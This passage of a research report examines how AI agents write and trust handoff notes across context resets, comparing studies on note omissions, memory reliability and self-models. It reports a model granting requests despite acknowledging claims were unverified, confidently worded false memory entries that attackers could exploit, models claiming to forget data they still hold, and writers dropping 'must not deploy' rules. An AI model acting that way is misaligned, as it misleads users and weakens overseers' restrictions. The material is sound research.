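| Plain statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Same claim, from a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Same claim, from an official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an administrator | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Expressions of doubt made a large difference, but the stated source had almost no effect on any model except Haiku. The word "reportedly" was an exception, because four of the five models treated it like a plain statement. In 18 of 19 such cases, Sonnet acknowledged in its explanation that the claim was unverified and granted the request anyway.

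A later instance that judges a note by its wording can be misled if the wording was changed when the note was written. Kwon tested two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. Both turned a casual remark about Alice's promotion into a confident, dated statement in all five phrasings tested. Telling the model to keep the speaker's doubts cut wrong grants from 45% to 10% and left well-founded statements usable. An agent writing notes before a reset can also keep its doubts, for example by recording "the cause is probably the timeout" if that is all it knows.

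Attackers can also easily exploit trust based on wording. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory that estimates each entry's reliability from its wording. On a test with contradictory and outdated entries, it scored 100, while a memory that always kept the latest entry scored 67. But it gave a confidently worded false entry a reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore limits trust in an entry to the lower of its source and content ratings, so that confident wording can't make up for a doubtful source.

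Kwon's notes came from users and official records, never from an earlier instance of the model reading them. Hu and Ramachandran came a little closer to testing that case by presenting the same wrong item as a memory, a document or an earlier message, alongside the correct value. Their smallest model followed the memory 31% of the time, the document 62% and the message 22%. The largest followed each of them less than 4% of the time. If the models took memories for their own recollections, they should have followed them more often than documents, but they didn't do so consistently. In a separate test, removing a label that identified the item as notes raised reliance on it by 23 to 39 percentage points. Both results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so stronger models may behave differently.

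*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged something more leniently when it appeared in their own earlier turn of the conversation, but that telling them they had written it made little difference. Agents might therefore be less critical of a summary that the harness presents as their own previous message than of the same text in a file, though nobody seems to have tested this with handoff notes.

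Labels can matter more when they show whether a note applies to the reader's situation. In *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), agents had login details in memory, some belonging to people other than the user making the request. Naming the owner in the notes made little difference to how agents used the user's own details, but a large difference to how they used other people's. Agents can therefore use information about where a note's contents come from, at least when it bears directly on the task.

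On this evidence, over-trust looks more like a habit of deferring to confident text than a mistake about the reader's own memory. Nakayashiki's agents fit this account too, since they followed the stale note when they saw it alone and the current record when they saw both. There is too little evidence on distrust for a similar judgement. A reader that didn't recognise an earlier instance as the author could still use the note, just as KC and Budathoki's agents benefited from notes by other models. Distrust that is sensible caution should grow with the likely harm and disappear after a quick check, while distrust that comes from a failure to recognise the author should ease when the reader learns who wrote the note.

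An agent with an accurate self-model would have reason not to trust its notes too much, because the instance that wrote them had the same weights and was prone to the same mistakes. If a later instance only thinks the problem through again, it may repeat an error and take the agreement as confirmation. Running the tests or opening the configuration file gives it evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

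## Telling a false self-model from a limit of skill

An agent may leave a gap in a note because it expected the reader to remember the session or because it misjudged what to include, and the note looks the same either way. To find the cause, researchers can change one thing about the agent's situation and see whether its notes change.

| Test | Result that suggests a false self-model | Result that suggests a limit of skill |
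|---|---|---|
| Ask the writer about the needed facts just before it writes | It knows them but omits them for a later self | It doesn't know them |
| Name a stranger as the reader in place of a later self | The stranger gets a fuller note | Both notes have the same gaps |
| Tell the writer plainly what the reader will and won't have | The gaps close | The gaps remain |
| Tell some writers, truthfully, that their context will be erased and others that it will stay | Both groups write the same notes | Writers facing a reset record more, but choose or word it badly |
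| Ask the agent how its memory works and compare the answer with its notes | The answer is wrong, and the notes have the gaps it predicts | The answer is right, and the notes still have gaps |

Researchers should ask a copy of the writer with the same context about the needed facts. Asking the writer itself would give it a hint, and it would probably put the answers in its note. Researchers also can't skip this step by assuming that a model that learns well will write good notes. In Liu's games, GPT-5.6 Luna learned more from its own history than GPT-6 Luna did, but lost a larger share of what it had learned when passing it on.

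### A worked example

Suppose researchers interrupt coding agents partway through their tasks. For each task, the researchers have a list of facts that the next instance will need. All the figures here are invented.

| Measurement | Share of the needed facts |
|---|---|
| Known to the writers | 90% |
| In notes to a stranger | 80% |
| In notes to a later self | 55% |
| In notes to a later self, after a plain reminder of what a reset erases | 78% |

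Let K be the share the writers know. The shortfall in the notes to a later self then splits into three parts:

$$100 - N_{\text{self}} = (100 - K) + (K - N_{\text{stranger}}) + (N_{\text{stranger}} - N_{\text{self}})$$

$$45 = 10 + 10 + 25$$

The writers never found out 10% of the facts, so a belief about memory can't explain why those are missing. They knew another 10% but omitted them even when writing for a stranger, whom they had no reason to think would remember the session. Both gaps suggest a limit of skill. Another 25% were missing only when the reader was a later self. The writers had shown that they knew these facts and could put them in a note, so this gap suggests a false self-model. When given the reminder, they included 23 of those 25 percentage points, which supports this interpretation.

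If notes to strangers had also contained 55% of the facts, the whole shortfall would have been due to limited skill. If the reminder had raised the figure only to 57%, the writers might have already known what a reset erases but had a habit of writing tersely to themselves, as people do.

The reminder needs a control, because any reminder might make a writer more careful. Some writers should get a message of the same length that asks for a complete note but doesn't mention memory. If the figure for their notes also rises to 78%, the facts about the reset made no difference.

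A writer might also give a "stranger" extra background because it thinks the stranger is a different kind of system. A better comparison would be to tell one group of writers that the reader is "you, after a context reset" and the other that the reader is "another instance of your model that has not seen this session". Both descriptions are true of the same reader, so any consistent difference between the notes must come from how the writer thinks about that reader.

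### When a shorter note is not a mistake

If an agent writes different notes for a later instance of itself than for a stranger, the difference is an error only if the later instance does worse as a result. The later instance has the same weights as the writer, so the writer can rightly leave out what those weights supply. The researchers who list the facts the notes need may have included some that any instance of the model could work out.

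The researchers can check by giving both kinds of notes to fresh instances of the same model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that these readers finish 70% of their tasks with either note. Then the 25 points missing from the shorter note were unnecessary background, and the shorter note was better. If the readers finish 70% with the note for a stranger but 50% with the note for a later self, the writers left something important out of the second note. The researchers should also count the readers' steps, since a reader may finish the task but waste an hour rediscovering a fact.

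KC and Budathoki's experiment suggests that a copy of the writer may need less information in a note than a different model would. Qwen's summaries cut the median number of events by 46% for Qwen but by only 33% for Gemma and 30% for Devstral, while the full log helped all three about equally. But Qwen might just be better at working from short notes.

### Changing the reader

No published experiment seems to have changed only the stated reader of a handoff note. The closest evidence comes from a clue-giving game in *Beneath the Surface* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had received the same background story, and their two opponents had not. When the two models were told that they shared the story, they often referred to it in their clues. When they weren't told, their reasoning showed little sign that either had worked out that they shared it, even though they could remember the previous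 three rounds.

What a model writes can therefore depend on what it has been told about its reader's knowledge, even when that knowledge stays the same. This gives some support to the worry that calling the reader "you" in a compaction prompt could suggest a shared memory. But the models in the game failed to notice common ground that existed, which is the opposite of assuming a shared memory that doesn't exist.

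There is better evidence on how agents write for strangers. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, had eight models carry out research and business projects for a scripted requester, who saw the agent's replies but not its work. Another model took the requester's position and checked whether each reply was understandable, was in the right language and answered the request. Of 480 replies, 54% failed. The failure rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5, and was 70% for replies that followed three or more rounds of tool use.

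Many of the failures look like the note about "the fix we settled on". Labels the agent had coined during its work, such as "crn_hierbm25_L", appeared in 42% of the failed replies. About half of these labels came from the agent's own files, tool calls or notes from earlier sessions. Later instances can therefore pick up such labels from an agent's notes and use them with people who have never seen them.

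The reader here was a person, so the agents can't have left things out because they expected a later self to remember. They may have wrongly assumed that the requester could see their work, since the system prompt didn't say who would read the replies. That would be a false belief about the reader but not about the agents' own memory. Either way, agents write many unusable messages without being mistaken about a context reset.

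### Telling the writer the facts

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether information about the reader helps. They had the models rewrite their replies at 256 points in the projects, with the preceding work unchanged.

| Added instruction | Replies that failed | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 1.41 |
| A notice that the user has seen only their own messages and the agent's earlier replies | 50% | 1.34 |
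| The same notice, with a list of what the reply must contain | 43% | 1.07 |

The notice alone had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from chance. The list of what to include consisted of an answer to the latest message, the work done, the result, the next step, where to check the evidence, and a definition of every name the user hadn't seen. The result resembles that of Hunt and colleagues' migration experiment, in which writers who knew about the reset still left out a crucial number until their instructions named it. If a false belief about the reader were the main problem, correcting the belief should have helped more than it did. However, the notice was in the system prompt and the list arrived just before the model wrote its reply, so some of the list's advantage may come from that timing.

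In another condition, the models wrote the reply in a new conversation, working from a record of the project. They failed 47% of the time, which was not reliably better than the default. A model that knows the work only from a record has no memories of the session that it could assume the reader shares, so the shared-memory assumption is unlikely to explain its failures.

Some agents write no useful notes, even when the prompt describes the reset correctly. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, had agents answer questions about whole books with a context window of about 16,000 tokens. The prompt explained that when the window filled up, the agent would lose everything it had read except the question and its saved notes. GPT-5.5 wrote no notes on 337 questions. GLM-5.3 produced no valid notes in 12,000 trial runs. A valid set had to include a note in every window that ended in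 a reset and avoid near-duplicates, so GLM-5.3 may have written notes that broke one of these rules.

These agents had the information, but it's less clear that they had a false picture of their memory. GPT-5.5 gave its answer in the required format only 21.4% of the time, so it was ignoring other parts of the prompt too. The study had no comparison group whose prompt left out the explanation, so nobody knows whether the explanation made a difference.

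*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports something similar for coding agents. The agents had a memory tool that worked and instruction files that mentioned memory 32 times, but they wrote at most one voluntary note in any of five runs. In a further run, the store held four relevant notes, and the agent never looked at them in 114 turns. When the harness put an index of the notes into an agent's context, the agent opened every entry within seconds. An agent that expects to finish in one session has little reason to write notes, so the missing notes may not be a mistake, but the failure to read relevant notes is harder to justify.

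A plain statement can also help a model that already has the right belief. In Zhang's role-playing experiment, adding a sentence that said the character didn't speak the language reduced the leak of overheard facts by 32.7 points, or about half, although most of the models already knew this. In the worked example, the reminder could likewise have recovered the 23 points by getting the writers to use a true belief they already had. Asking a copy of the writer about the reset beforehand would show whether it had that belief.

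### Changing what survives

A context reset happens after the agent has written its note, so it can only influence the note if the agent has some sign that it is coming. The test in the table therefore changes what the agents are told as well as what happens to them. An agent whose self-model guides its notes should write far more when it expects its context to be erased. If it writes the same note either way, it is probably following a habit or an instruction. Cognition's experience with context anxiety shows that a model can respond to such information, but nobody there compared the contents of notes.

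One study changed what survived a reset without changing the prompt's description of it. Zhang and colleagues trained their MEMENTO agent, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, with full resets. They then tested one version both with full resets and with a method that also keeps everything since the latest note. Under the second method, the prompt still said, incorrectly, that only the question and the notes would survive. The agent answered 66.3% of questions correctly with this method and 65.4% with full resets. Its notes evidently worked about equally well whether or not the description was accurate, but the researchers don't report whether the notes changed.

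A second study, with a more suggestive result, changed both what survived and what the agent was told about it. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with several methods of managing its context. In one, only a summary survived each compaction. In another, GrepMem, the agent could also search a complete log of its past for words or patterns. Both used the same compaction prompt, which told the model that its context "is full and will be reset", but after the first compaction the harness also told the GrepMem agent that it could search its full history. On long streams of records, this agent wrote shorter summaries.

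A short summary is consistent with the earlier rule for choosing items, because the agent can easily recover a missing detail from a searchable log. The agent may have understood from information the harness provided that the log preserved its past, and written less for that reason. Or training may have rewarded shorter summaries in that harness without the agent representing the reason. Researchers could test this by removing the search tool, telling the agent, and checking whether its next summary is longer.

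### Comparing words with notes

An agent's account of its own memory is weak evidence by itself. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that language models with a store of past conversations fail to delete information when a user asks them to forget it, even when they claim to have forgotten it. The information can survive in later messages that depended on the original one. A model that says "I've forgotten that" may only be replying politely to the request.

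Comparing an agent's answers with its notes is more useful. Suppose an agent says that it will remember the session after a reset, then writes a note full of references that only a reader who remembered the session could follow. Believing that it will remember would lead it to leave those gaps, so the answer and the note together are fairly good evidence of a false self-model. If the agent gives the same wrong answer but writes a complete note, it is probably following instructions regardless of its stated belief. If it describes the reset correctly and its note still has gaps, then either it lacks skill or it isn't using what it knows.

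No one seems to have collected both kinds of evidence from the same agents. The agent that Waites questioned gave a wrong answer about its own compaction, but separate software had written the summary, so there was no note by the agent to compare with that answer.

### Training agents to write better notes

Developers can also improve notes through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. An agent trained this way might write good notes without understanding its memory any better.

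One method, called SUPO, comes from Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*. It trains the model in a harness whose compaction keeps only the original prompt and the summary. A long task becomes a series of segments, each ending in a summary except the last, which ends in an answer. In simplified form, training changes the weights θ in the direction

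$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_i \left(\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t}) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid c_i)\right)\right]$$

*a* is an action within segment *i*, *z* is the summary at the end of that segment, and *c* is the context the model had when it produced each. The reward *R* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Because the same *R* multiplies both terms, a summary becomes more likely when the instances that inherit it answer correctly. The formula does not measure what the agent believes about itself.

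Lu and colleagues report that success rates rose by 3.2 percentage points on a function-calling test and 14.0 on a difficult search test, compared with training without such summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) also trains summaries and actions together, and finds that success depends on how good the summaries are.

The gains don't always appear. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with the SUPO approach, its average accuracy over five tests barely changed, from 30.0% to 29.8%. On sessions with three research questions, accuracy fell from 45.2% to 38.1%. Part of that drop is probably noise, since an evaluation shortly before the end of training gave 42.9%. The same training raised GrepMem's average from 60.5% to 66.4%. Its largest gain, from 75.0% to 95.3%, was in finding and counting entries in service logs, where the agent probably learned to search better. An agent can evidently get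 better at long tasks without getting better at writing notes.

The MEMENTO experiments show why reward alone may not be enough. When the agent had no prior examples of note-taking, reinforcement learning made it stop compacting its context almost entirely within 20 training steps. It learned to finish within one window, which is reasonable if it can't write useful notes. Zhang and colleagues then had GLM-5.3 add notes to about 6,000 completed runs and trained the agent to imitate them.

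| Training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 42.4% |
| Reinforcement only | 57.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 66.3% |

Reinforcement can only strengthen behaviour that the agent sometimes shows. The examples introduced that behaviour, and a reward that included a bonus for valid notes made it reliable.

GLM-5.3 had also written a line of plausible private reasoning to go before each note. In a sample run, the trained agent reasons that if it loses its line numbers it will have to redo all its searches, which sounds like an accurate self-model. But its next note begins "Follow-up checks in window two" while the agent is still in its first window. It most likely picked up both phrases from its training examples. This is only one run, but it shows that an agent can write timely notes, and give a sensible reason for them, while being wrong about its own context.

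Better notes therefore don't require better self-knowledge, although training could produce both. An agent trained in a single fixed harness needs only one good note-writing habit. But suppose an agent trained in many harnesses, some of which kept a searchable log and some of which erased everything, and was always told which kind it was in. It would earn more reward by fitting its notes to that information than by writing the same kind of note every time. If it learned to do this, it would have a working self-model of what carries over to later instances.

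### Objections to the tests

Someone could argue that no note, however good, can show that an agent has a self-model. A model is trained on many examples of people handing over work, and could write a good note by imitating them. It might also be following instructions, such as the header of the memory file in *Is this machine playing?*. The training experiments show that reward can also produce good notes.

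Imitation could explain a single good note, but it could much less easily explain notes that change when the facts do. An agent that imitates human handoffs has no obvious reason to shorten its note when it learns that a log will survive, or to lengthen it when it learns that the log is gone. If it does both, in harnesses unlike any it trained in, then something in it represents where its memory is stored and guides what it writes. That meets this report's definition of a self-model, wherever the ability came from.

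A terse note could come from a writer that expects its reader to remember, one that wants to save tokens, or one that thinks the task is nearly over. Further tests can help tell these apart, because each explanation predicts different behaviour in other situations. A writer that wants to save tokens should be just as terse with strangers, and one that thinks the task is nearly over should write more when told that days of work remain. Some ambiguity will be left after every test, as it is with people, so a sceptic could still object that behaviour never settles what an agent believes.

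The hardest case is an agent that holds a correct belief and doesn't use it, like the models in Zhang's scenes. It seems odd to say that such an agent has a false self-model, because it isn't wrong about anything. But it might write a good note for a stranger, so it isn't simply a poor writer either. Under the definition used here, its self-model isn't working on that point, because the belief doesn't guide what it does. The distinction may matter little to a developer, since a reminder at the right moment could help in both cases. It matters more to people who want to know what agents understand about themselves, and they need to put the question to a copy of the writer.

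### A verdict on each error

The percentages below are rough judgements of how likely a limit of skill is to be the main cause, given current agents and ordinary harnesses.

| Error | Likelier main cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out what only the writer knew | Skill | About 65% |
| Leaving out what the writer had not worked out | Skill | About 95% |
| Weakening requirements and warnings | Skill | About 75% |
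| Trusting a note too much | Skill | About 70% |
| Doubting a note needlessly | No verdict | Too little evidence |

**Leaving out what only the writer knew.** Agents also write badly for strangers, and a list of required contents helps them more than a description of the reader does. Both results suggest a limit of skill rather than a false self-model. Confidence is low because nobody has run the most direct test, which is to measure the gap between notes to a stranger and notes to a later self. The clue-giving game also showed that models write differently when they believe their reader shares their knowledge. If researchers found a gap of 25 points, as in the worked example, and it made readers do worse, the verdict should change to a false self-model.

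A writer can't record a rule it hasn't worked out, whatever it believes about its memory. The writers in Liu's experiment also knew they were writing for "the next player", and they did much better when they could read the full record. A false self-model could still contribute indirectly. An agent that wrongly thinks its context is nearly full may stop before it has understood the problem, and one that expects to keep its raw observations may not save them for a reader who could make sense of them. Replacing "the next player" with "yourself, with no memory of this game" in Liu's materials would directly test the effect of the stated reader, because it would change the description of the reader but not what the writer knows.

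**Weakening requirements and warnings.** Writers lose restrictions even in handoffs to agents with other roles, which they have no reason to think share their commitments. As the history grows longer, writers lose more restrictions, and the rules have less effect on the model's own choices even before any compaction. A false self-model predicts none of these patterns. Writers may still be making the narrower mistake described earlier, understanding that their facts will disappear but expecting their commitments to last. To test for that, researchers could ask a copy of the writer whether the next instance will still know that it must not deploy, then check whether the answer predicts which notes omit the rule.

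**Trusting a note too much.** The reader makes this error, so it needs different tests. Researchers would vary who the reader thinks wrote the note and whether the reader can easily check its claims. The experiments that changed a note's stated source mostly found small effects, while confident wording had a large effect, so general deference to confident text is the better explanation. The main reason to doubt this explanation is that none of those experiments used a real handoff note from an earlier instance of the same model.

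**Doubting a note needlessly.** No experiment has clearly shown an agent rejecting a correct note because it didn't recognise the work as its own. Caution alone doesn't seem to make notes useless. KC and Budathoki told their readers to treat each note as historical evidence and to inspect the repository before relying on it, and those readers still needed far fewer steps than readers without notes. To test for a false self-model, researchers could give a correct note to two groups of readers and tell only one group that an earlier instance did the work and lost its context. If only the uninformed group repeated the work, the likely cause would be that it lacked this self-knowledge.
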